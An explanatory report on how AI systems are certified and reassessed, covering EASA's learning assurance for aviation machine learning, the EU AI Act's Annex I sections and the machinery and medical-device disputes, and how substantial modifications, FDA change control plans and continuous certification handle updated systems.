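EASA first approves the company that designs an aircraft. To become an approved design organisation, the company needs a system in which engineers check whether other people's calculations and tests demonstrate compliance. An approved company can sign off minor design changes itself.

For each new aircraft type, the company and EASA agree which airworthiness requirements apply and how the company will show that it meets each one, for example by calculation, laboratory tests or test flights. EASA chooses which evidence to examine closely, mainly according to risk. It issues a type certificate when the company has shown compliance, and every aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

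Pilots, air traffic controllers and many maintenance engineers need a personal licence. An airline pilot must pass theory examinations and a flight test, qualify for the particular type of aircraft and undergo regular simulator checks. These requirements are much closer to a practical test of oversight than the multiple-choice examinations for AI auditors.

These approvals depend on one another, because designers make assumptions about what pilots will do. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automated function that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The case shows that an assessor may not see the most important evidence,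 even in a sector with strict rules and long experience.

### Learning assurance

Aviation engineers classify failures by their consequences. For large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For software, the industry therefore relies on a disciplined development process, which is stricter when the possible consequences are more serious. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, and check that the tests exercise all the code.

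Machine learning breaks this chain. Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. No line of code corresponds to the requirement "recognise a wet runway", because the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Testing the network on one image may run nearly all of its code, but gives little information about how the network will process another image. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, describe this as a gap in the current approach to certification.

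EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, a set of planned checks on data, training and the finished model that takes over the role of tracing requirements to code. The concept goes back to a joint study with the Swiss company Daedalean, described in Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. For the runway finder, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The company defines the operational domain, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres' visibility.
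2. It turns the requirements for the system into requirements for the data, such as enough images of wet runways and low sun, and checks that the collected images meet them.
3. It trains the network and records the settings, so that others can reproduce the process.
4. It tests the trained network on images kept apart from training, including difficult ones.
5. It transfers the network to the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because faster or less precise calculations may change the results.
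6. It tests the complete system in simulators and in flight, and checks that the system warns the pilot outside its domain.

The second step can require a very large collection of images. If the domain includes four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, ten types of runway and six distances, there are 1,200 combinations. To show that the error rate is below 1% in each combination, the company needs 299 independent images of each, all processed without an error, or 358,800 in total. Consecutive frames from one video do not count as independent. A limit of 1% is still far too high for a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, so engineers would have to combine the camera with other instruments, or use it only where the pilot can land without it.

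EASA says AI assurance is meant to provide evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This approach still depends on immature technical methods, such as those for predicting how a neural network will perform on new images. EASA commissioned a two-year research project to find suitable methods, and it names LNE, the French laboratory that certifies AI development processes, as one of the three partners.

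### European rulemaking and ED-324/ARP6983

EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal provides technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team, but not systems that act without human oversight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

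In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that under the first proposal it will initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. A model that stops learning before it enters service gives the assessor a fixed object to examine, but it cannot adapt by itself when airports or weather patterns change.

Companies also need an agreed way to show that they meet such rules. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a standard for the development of aircraft and ground equipment that contains machine learning. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page shows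 it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026.

Until the standard and the detailed rules are ready, applicants have to agree methods with the authority case by case. American researchers face similar difficulties. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, describes great potential for uses such as collision avoidance but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

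### Common foundations and the strain of machine learning

All three sectors assess a product for a defined use. The mammogram software is assessed for its intended patients, the taxi for certain roads and weather, and the runway finder for a minimum visibility. Users do not always stay within these limits. Ren and colleagues found that use in ways the maker had not expected was the most often reported problem among the 43 recalled AI devices, affecting 12 of them.

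Even careful users may take a machine-learning system beyond its limits without knowing it. A hospital that buys a new scanner still examines the same kinds of patients, but the new images may differ from the training data in ways that no radiologist can see. Windecker and colleagues list changes in equipment and in the patient population as reasons to monitor AI devices continuously.

Engineers in these sectors also know the main hazards, such as a missed tumour, a collision or a loss of control. With conventional equipment, they can trace each hazard to a failed part or a wrong instruction. A neural network can misclassify an image even though nothing has broken, and nobody can list all the images it will misclassify. One remedy is an independent safeguard, such as a second sensor or a simpler program that can override the network. In mammography the safeguard is the radiologist, but Dratsch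 and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions often mislead even experienced radiologists.

Incident data help each sector correct what its assessors missed. Aviation has the strongest tradition of investigating incidents, with flight recorders and independent investigators who publish their findings. Machine learning makes incidents harder to interpret, because a certain number of errors is normal. If the mammogram software finds 90% of cancers and a clinic sees 50 cancers a year, the clinic should expect about five misses a year, and eight or more in 12% of years by chance alone. Eight misses in one year would therefore be weak evidence that the software had become worse. If twenty such clinics pooled their records and all used the same version of the software, they would expect about 100 misses a year, and 150 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

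## Cross-sector and sector-specific assessment compared

Software that reads mammograms and software that locates runways can both misclassify an image, yet different bodies assess them against different requirements. Cross-sector rules apply to AI whatever its use, while sector-specific rules apply to one industry or type of product. Some systems of assessment combine a general AI law with a product law.

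| Form | Source of the requirements for AI | Assessor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sector | General AI law | The provider, or a body designated under that law | Screening of job applications in the EU |
| Cross-sector requirements in a sector procedure | General AI law | The sector's usual assessor | Medical devices in the EU |
| Sector rules based on cross-sector requirements | Sector law, which takes over content from the general law | The sector's usual assessor | Aircraft and machinery in the EU |
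| Sector-specific | Sector law alone | The sector's usual assessor | Medical devices in the US |

### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A now contains eleven, on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law provides for third-party assessment. The maker then follows the product law's procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. A notified body could therefore check the mammogram software's training data for bias and review its clinical evaluation in the same procedure.

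Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps this option only by also following harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for that system. The option will be of little use if these standards or specifications are not ready by August 2028, when the requirements start to apply to such products.

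Section B covers aircraft, cars, trains, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. Most of the AI Act does not apply to these products. Instead, the Commission has to consider the Act's requirements when it writes later rules under the sector law. In aviation, for example, it must take them "into account", but it has no deadline. An aircraft maker therefore has to meet only the AI Act requirements that aviation rules have adopted.

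### The case for cross-sector rules

The best argument for cross-sector rules is that some uses of AI have no sector assessor. No product safety authority examined recruitment software before employers began to use it. Anti-discrimination laws applied, but rejected applicants rarely know they have a case. Under purely sector-specific rules, such software would probably reach employers without any required assessment.

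Supporters also expect cross-sector rules to protect people equally, but the same wording can lead to very different levels of protection. The AI Act sets the same requirements on data and accuracy for software that screens job applicants as for software that reads mammograms. However, a notified body examines the mammogram software, while the supplier of the recruitment software assesses its own product, and each supplier chooses its own accuracy limits.

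Shared methods are a more solid benefit. The same formula gives the number of test cases needed whether a system deals with job applications, tumours or runways, and many methods for testing security are also the same. Common standards also save scarce experts from writing similar documents for each industry. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) warned that exempting all regulated products would strain the standards bodies and the Commission and lead to inconsistent rules. The delays to the existing standards make this plausible.

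Cross-sector rules should also prevent gaps between industries, because under Section B a sector has no special requirements for AI until someone writes them. But the cross-sector route has not been faster so far. EASA has already published a proposal for aviation, while makers of products in Section A do not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

### The case for sector rules

Sector assessors know the hazards of the products they assess. The FDA, for instance, drew on such knowledge when it refused to exempt radiology software. But sector assessors may still overlook the typical faults of AI. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks that the AI Act adds to product law. Clinical evidence has long been used in medicine, yet Windecker and colleagues found that few summaries of AI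 devices give results by sex.

A second argument is that these sectors already have assessors. In *AI Act und MDR/IVDR*, a 2025 letter to the health ministry, the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI pointed out that notified bodies need a second designation for AI. Slow designation could delay good products, but designation is also a check on whether a body experienced with catheters and pacemakers can assess a neural network.

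The third argument, that sector rules avoid double assessment, is weaker than it sounds. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that after the machinery transfer a manufacturer will not need separate assessments for its AI component and the complete machine. But Section A had already combined the AI Act's requirements with the product procedure. Under Section A, manufacturers do have to reconcile two sets of requirements and two sets of standards. This costs money, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much.

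### How machinery moved to Section B

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not change the rules for machinery. The European Parliament sought to remove all the product sectors in Section A from the AI Act's direct requirements, arguing that these sectors already had strict rules and that another layer would duplicate work. According to Caroli, industry lobbied hard for the exemption, but most member states had little sympathy for it. The Commission was also firmly opposed at first.

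German Chancellor Friedrich Merz supported industry's position and lobbied other governments and the Commission. techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached* reports that the talks collapsed over this issue on 28 April 2026. France and Italy then backed Germany, and on 7 May the negotiators reached a compromise that moved only machinery, one of twelve sectors, to Section B. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that industry associations had wanted more changes for industrial AI, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection.

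The choice of machinery resulted more from bargaining than from evidence that it differs from lifts or toys. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment for the Omnibus, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Ireland document that includes a UK government memorandum. The Commission did publish a supporting analysis, but it covered a proposal that did not reclassify machinery.

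The immediate effect may be small, because the UK government, after talking to businesses, expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk at present. A machine counts only if its AI is a safety component and EU machinery law lists the product for third-party assessment, even if the maker can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. Software that only makes a packing machine faster does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone.

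### What the machinery rules must contain by August 2028

The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It will do so through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and Council. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect:

- the AI Act's requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity
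- the provider's quality management system (Article 17)
- the keeping of automatic logs (Article 19)
- monitoring after sale (Article 72)
- reports of serious incidents (Article 73)

The Commission must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which is a much firmer duty than the one in aviation.

The list still omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI and to tell workers before introducing it. Other EU law requires employers to inform and train workers about their equipment, but not specifically about AI. The list also omits the Act's rules on a notified body's access to training data and models. The Commission can use this power to add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but not to give assessors new rights.

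*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes the transfer as a two-year limbo for workers. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. Nobody can find out why, because the forklift kept no record.

The transfer did not cause this delay, because the AI Act's requirements would also have started to apply in August 2028 if machinery had stayed in Section A. The main risk is that the Commission misses its deadline, which would leave forklifts without the AI requirements that lifts would have. The Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. To leave them the full period, the Commission would have to adopt the act by early April 2028, and manufacturers might see the final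 text only four months before it applies.

The Machinery Regulation already covers part of the forklift problem. Control systems that have "self-evolving" behaviour and can operate with some autonomy must record data on their safety decisions, and makers must be able to keep the data for a year. But the record is for answering requests from authorities, so it may not help the driver or a safety representative. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stopped learning before sale.

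Until standards for AI in machinery exist, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications to gain a presumption of conformity with the new AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee. They are right about the period before the delegated acts apply, because a presumption of conformity has no effect without a requirement to conform to. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will still apply in the meantime, so a maker cannot lawfully sell a forklift with an unsafe brake that uses AI.

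### The power to limit overlapping duties

For the eleven laws still in Section A, the legislators chose a less drastic solution. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where makers do not have to meet duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act because the product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must name the AI systems, duties and conditions involved, and the exemptions must not reduce the overall level of protection.

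For the mammogram software, the Commission could decide that some of the AI Act's duties on risk management, documentation and quality management add nothing to the device rules. Dropping the duty to examine training data for bias would be harder to justify, because the Medical Device Regulation has no equally detailed rule. The Commission's power does not extend to Article 72, so the maker would still have to monitor the software after sale.

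Comparing duties one by one takes longer than moving a whole law to Section B, but it requires the Commission to show where they overlap. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers can combine the two sets of duties, and request standards that help them comply with both.

### The dispute over medical devices

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the laws on medical devices and laboratory tests that would also move both to Section B. This would matter more than the machinery transfer, because few machines currently meet the conditions for high-risk AI. Most diagnostic software does meet them, since it needs a notified body.

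Business groups complain of overlapping rules. The association of German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) argues that the AI Act adds complexity for medical software, which already faces demanding device rules. Specialists at a Barcelona conference also called for a more streamlined framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

Associations of notified bodies and testing companies want to keep medical devices under the AI Act. ZWP online (2026) describes an open letter in which four of them also opposed the Commission's plans for fewer unannounced audits. They warned of consequences for patients and for the notified bodies' economic basis. The associations' members earn money from assessments, and device makers save money when there are fewer, so neither side is neutral about how many are necessary. In September, TÜV-Verband accused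 the reformers of using the device reform to take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

Consumer and medical groups opposed the broader exemption the Parliament had sought for all regulated products. According to a report reposted on longform.social, forty consumer, medical and academic organisations warned in an open letter against reopening core elements of the AI Act.

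The Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version of the reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December 2026, health ministers reached a political agreement on a compromise from the Irish Council presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, published the same day, TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the changes but warned that the ministers' position would mean fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. It suggested that assessments should instead be less extensive and cheaper for makers with a proven record of quality.

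Medical devices remain in Section A at least until the Parliament and Council agree on a final law. If the devices are moved out of it, patients' protection will depend largely on whether the device rules must incorporate the AI Act's requirements by a fixed date, as the machinery rules must, or only take them into account.

### How other countries divide assessment

Other countries also combine general and sector bodies, but their general assessments are mostly voluntary or limited to certain kinds of AI.

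| Country | General assessment of AI | Sector assessment |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Voluntary assurance services; no general AI law | Product laws, such as those for machinery |
| US | No federal scheme; some state and city laws | FDA review of medical devices; self-certification of cars |
| China | Security assessments and algorithm filings for some public generative AI services, overseen by the Cyberspace Administration | Medical products regulator registers AI devices |
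| Singapore | Voluntary testing and accreditation of testers through IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation | Health Sciences Authority regulates AI medical devices |

Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement, but the UK has not decided whether the AI Act should apply there. The Department for the Economy document confirms that the new AI requirements for machinery will apply directly in Northern Ireland regardless. A factory robot there will therefore have to meet requirements drawn from the AI Act, but a system that screens job applications will not. In Great Britain, the government plans to align its machinery law with the EU's and is still considering what to require of AI.

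### One safety component in two robots

Suppose a company makes a camera module that uses a neural network to detect a human hand near a robot arm and stop the arm. It sells the same module to a maker of factory robots and a maker of surgical robots. Machinery law includes devices that detect people in its list of products for third-party assessment, so the module is high-risk in the factory as well as in the operating theatre.

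| | Factory robot | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Product law | Machinery Regulation (Section B) | Medical Device Regulation (Section A) |
| Source of AI requirements | Delegated act due by August 2028 | AI Act, from August 2028 |
| Assessor | Notified body, or the maker if the law allows it and suitable standards exist | Notified body |
| Assessor's access to training data | General rules of machinery law | Full access where relevant, under the AI Act |
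| Module supplier's duty to help the robot maker | Whatever their contract provides | Written agreement on information and technical access, required by the AI Act |

The surgical robot is also a machine, and the Medical Device Regulation requires such devices to meet machinery requirements where these are more specific than its own. Once the Commission has added AI requirements to machinery law, some of them could therefore apply to the surgical robot on top of the AI Act's, even though the transfer was meant to reduce overlap.

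The two assessors can share tests of the camera's electronics and the module's resistance to cyberattacks, as well as records of how the company trained the network, because these are largely the same for both robots. But each robot needs its own tests of how well the module detects hands. To show with 95% confidence that the module misses fewer than 0.1% of hands, a laboratory needs 2,995 independent cases without a miss. If all of them show factory workers' hands, they provide little evidence of how well the module detects a surgeon's bloodstained gloves under bright lamps, so the surgical robot needs another 2,995.

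The right sensitivity setting also differs between the factory and the operating room. If the company makes the module more sensitive, it misses fewer hands but stops the arm more often without reason. At an average of one false stop every ten hours, a factory that runs the robot for 4,000 hours a year would have about 400 false stops, and would lose less than seven hours of production if each lasted a minute. At the same rate, about a quarter of three-hour operations would have at least one false stop, perhaps while an instrument was inside the patient. The surgical robot may need a less sensitive setting, or a safe way to hold or withdraw the instrument instead of stopping.

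A cross-sector standard could specify how both laboratories should count missed hands and false stops, and how many cases they should test. Only people who know factories or surgery can decide how many of each error are acceptable. If medical devices also move to Section B, the module's maker will have to follow two sets of AI requirements for the same neural network, and whether they match will depend on how the Commission writes them.

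## Reassessment when a system changes

If the maker of the camera module retrains its neural network, the 2,995 test cases apply to a network the robot no longer uses. Suppliers of AI systems often make such changes, and they also replace the underlying model, connect the system to new tools or adjust its settings. Even if they change nothing, the system may encounter people or objects unlike those in the tests. A certificate refers to an identified system, so someone has to decide whether the system in use is still the one the assessor examined.

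### When it is still the same system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies to AI the old philosophical question of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owner has replaced every plank. Ferrario's answer depends on the system's function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its "trustworthiness level". The profile is the set of commitments that define correct functioning, such as accuracy and fairness, and the level sums up how well the system meets them at a given time. A system that screens job applications could therefore get a new model and remain the same system, as long as it does the same job, under the same commitments, equally well.

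In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system. Under Ferrario's criterion, the new constraints and explanations alter the system's profile and make it a different system, unless the provider planned these changes in advance.

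Ferrario proposes combining the measurements into one index with a few bands, and considering reassessment when a system drops from one band to the next. This avoids a reassessment after every small fluctuation. But a single index can hide harm to a particular group. If the screening system becomes more accurate overall and less accurate for women over 50, its index may not move. A scheme owner could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each group. If the criterion is taken literally, a system that improves enough also becomes a new one, which would give suppliers a reason not to improve it.

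The same question arises for two copies in use at the same time. Suppose two employers run the same version of the screening system with different cut-off scores, and an authority finds that it discriminates at one of them. Ferrario argues that, when the AI is not part of a regulated product, the EU's AI Act has no criterion for deciding whether the finding also applies to the other employer's copy. A certification scheme can settle this in advance by naming the version and the permitted range of settings in its certificates.

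### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a *substantial modification*, even if only its current user will go on using it. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

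*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guidance on product rules. Under the guide, a maker who needs a new assessment after a modification does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves untouched.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so this exemption may not cover a provider whose engineers retrain the model every month. This probably makes little difference, because the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3 already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned.

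It is less clear how specific the plan must be. One supplier might write only that it will retrain the model monthly, while another specifies the data, the tests and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The first plan gives an assessor almost nothing to judge. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and that this choice determines who must reassess the system later.

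The word "affects" is also unclear. Retraining changes almost every score a little, and the Act does not state how large an effect must be or whether an improvement counts. The definition refers to a change that affects compliance, whereas the recital refers to one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Under the recital's wider wording, a supplier might have to reassess the system before knowing whether the change affects compliance.

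Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software does. Routine updates would generally stay exempt, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one. Such a check would be useful if, for example, each of 12 monthly updates raised the rate of wrongful rejections by 0.1 percentage points. No single update would look important, but the rate would climb from 0.3% to 1.5%. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input. Companies that update their software often would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, although the periodic check would add to their work. The Commission has announced guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the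 implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

The supplier of the screening system decides for itself whether a change is substantial, unlike the provider of a biometric system under Annex VII. If the change is substantial, the supplier also carries out the new assessment.

### How long certificates last

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a use listed in the AI Act and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment, each time for up to the same length. A supplement covering a later change is valid only while the main certificate is. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The provider can appeal the notified body's decision.

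The screening system has no such certificate, only its supplier's declaration, for which the Act sets no expiry date. The Act requires a second conformity assessment only if the supplier substantially modifies the system, however much the labour market changes.

### Changes made by other companies

Employers can modify a system too. In a case Schnurr describes, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the software to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and oblige it to assess the system. If the retailer only extended the software to all its vacancies, it would be less clear whether the change was substantial, because the purpose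 would still be recruitment.

The original supplier must give the new provider information and technical access. But Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires the retailer to tell the supplier about the modification, so the supplier may not know that anyone needs its help.

A change in one system can also make another work less well. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for older patients. The new estimates follow a different pattern, so the second system may raise alarms too late. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, since the provider planned the update and nobody changed the second system. An assessor who examined each system separately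 would miss the problem, so the hospital would have to test them together after every update.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The FDA allows makers of medical devices to seek approval for future changes along with the device by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the FDA first proposed a framework for changes to AI software in 2019 and issued final guidance on these plans in 2024.

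According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out those modifications without a new submission. A plan generally cannot cover a new intended use.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. It found that 28 of them (16.7%) had predetermined change control plans, which let makers carry out pre-agreed changes without a new submission. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology and four in neurology, and American companies made 17. These figures don't measure how often makers used the plans or whether patients benefited.

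One maker used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the rules for the update. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on data from patients whose records were not used to train it. The maker also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular subgroups.

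The fixed overall targets prevent the gradual decline possible in a chain of 510(k) comparisons, but the subgroup rule does not. A plan could prevent it for subgroups too by comparing every version with the original. Similarly, when another company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, US law requires it to use the version the FDA originally authorised, not one updated under the plan.

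A similar plan for the screening system might allow monthly retraining on the past year's applications if each new version wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants in each of four groups. The choice of test matters more here than in a single assessment. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1% in every group. If the plan requires 299 applications per group without an error, fewer than four of 12 monthly versions would pass on average. If it instead allows up to two errors among 628 applications per group, about 11 would pass, but the supplier would need 2,512 applications with agreed correct answers for each monthly test.

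Failing a test does little harm if the supplier can keep the previous version in use. But the plan also has to limit the number of attempts. A version exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing a test in a single group. If the supplier trains and tests ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

### Continuous certification

Under continuous certification, a certificate stays valid as long as monitoring data remain within set limits. Ferrario's bands could serve as these limits. In June 2024, people drafting the ISO/IEC guidance on AI schemes asked whether certification might remain valid indefinitely unless the system became, for example, less robust or less secure. On updates and patches in general, they said they were "not sure how to tackle this", and their draft listed continuous surveillance only as a subject to cover. The AIUC-1 scheme for AI agents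 partly implements continuous certification by repeating its technical tests at least every three months.

A supplier can easily record how many men and women the screening system shortlists each day, but to count wrongful rejections, recruiters have to reread rejected applications. Suppose the system rejects 1,600 applicants a month at one employer and four of them are qualified. If recruiters reread 200 at random, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the four. If a fault triples the number of wrongful rejections to 12, the chance rises to 80%. One month's check at one employer therefore cannot reliably distinguish a normal month from a bad one. If 20 such employers pooled their results, they would expect to find about 10 wrongful rejections in a normal month and about 30 after the fault, a difference too large to dismiss as chance.

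Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A certification body that suspended the certificate at every alarm would often do so when the system was sound, so it should first draw a larger sample.

Someone also has to verify the data. The supplier normally collects them and loses its certificate if they look bad, so it has the same motive as the factories in Gujarat to make the figures look better than they are. The certification body could reduce this risk by itself choosing which applications are reread.

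### Three activities after sale

Continuous certification uses monitoring data but differs from the monitoring that the AI Act requires of providers. Neither replaces the work of public authorities.

| Activity | Who does it | What it involves for the screening system | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Certification body | Repeated tests or audits, if the supplier has a voluntary certificate | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
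| Monitoring after sale | Supplier | Collection and analysis of data from employers for as long as they use the system | A correction or a new assessment |
| Market surveillance | Public authority | Checks on systems already in use, for example after a complaint | An order to correct or withdraw the system, or a fine |

A provider that loses a voluntary certificate can still sell the system lawfully, but Article 72 of the AI Act requires it to monitor the system so that it can evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has announced a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. Until providers measure the same things, authorities will find it hard to compare recruitment systems.

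### Four changes to the screening system

The three approaches lead to different results for the same change. The FDA does not regulate recruitment software, so the third column shows what would happen if another authority adopted the same kind of plan.

| Change | AI Act | Plan approved in advance | Continuous certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cut-off score | New assessment if the supplier did not foresee it and it affects compliance | No new review within the approved range | Check of error rates at the new score |
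| Monthly retraining | No new assessment if the supplier planned it | Set tests before each release | Check of each version in use |
| New language model | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | Covered only if the plan describes the replacement and its tests | Check in use, after the new model has begun to score applicants |
| Different applicants | No substantial modification, but a duty to monitor | Retraining, if the plan allows it | Alarm if the error rate exceeds the limit |

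Changing the cut-off score can matter more than changing the software. Suppose 0.2% of qualified applicants score below 60 and 3% score below 75. An employer that raises the cut-off from 60 to 75 would then reject 3% of qualified applicants, far above the 1% limit, without altering any code. Schnurr leaves open whether an employer that does this through the supplier's own settings page makes a substantial modification. If it does, the employer could become the provider by changing a setting. The supplier can avoid the problem by testing a range of cut-off scores and blocking any outside it.

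For monthly retraining, an FDA-approved plan and the AI Act could require much the same tests. However, the FDA reviews a maker's plan before any change takes place, while under the AI Act the supplier of the screening system approves its own plan.

When the developer of the language model replaces it, the screening supplier may have to switch to the new model, because developers retire old versions. The supplier can't easily describe a model that does not yet exist in its plan, but it can specify how it will test the new model. It could run 2,000 applications from qualified people through both models and examine the cases where they disagree. If the new model wrongly rejects 30 applicants whom the old one accepted, and accepts 10 whom the old one wrongly rejected, its error rate is one percentage point higher. This test requires access to both models at the same time, so the supplier's contract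 should guarantee a period of overlap.

The AI Act's definition requires a change to the system, so a shift in who applies is the hardest case for it. In the earlier example, the rate of wrongful rejections rose above the 1% limit at an employer with more applicants who had career gaps, although the supplier had changed nothing. The supplier's monitoring after sale should detect the rise, and the supplier would then have to correct the system. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance also discusses plans for monitoring devices after sale to detect such changes in the data.

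### Whether certification before release still makes sense

A certificate for one version soon goes out of date when the supplier updates its software often. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that approving a fixed version is not enough for AI because models change as they receive new data. One could go further and conclude that certification before release is pointless and that assessors should spend their time on systems in use.

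Monitoring alone does not protect the people whom a faulty system harms before the fault is detected. By the time twenty employers find 30 wrongful rejections in their samples, they have already turned away about 240 qualified applicants that month. Tests before release could have prevented some of these errors. Monitoring also needs an initial assessment to compare against. Schnurr notes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose, which makes it hard to judge whether a later change matters.

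Requiring a full reassessment of every change can delay urgent corrections. Suppose a supplier discovers that its hiring system underrates people with career gaps and corrects the fault within a day. If the system handles 50,000 applications a week and an assessor takes four weeks to approve the correction, the faulty version will process another 200,000 applications. A scheme could let the supplier release an urgent correction after a short set of tests and have the assessor review it afterwards. The supplier would have to record why the change was urgent, so that it could not use this route for ordinary updates.

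Plans approved in advance work well for routine changes but cannot cover every change. Ferrario considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate all permissible changes, especially for generative AI. A supplier that adds video interviews to a system assessed only on written applications needs a new assessment, even if it has an approved plan for monthly retraining.
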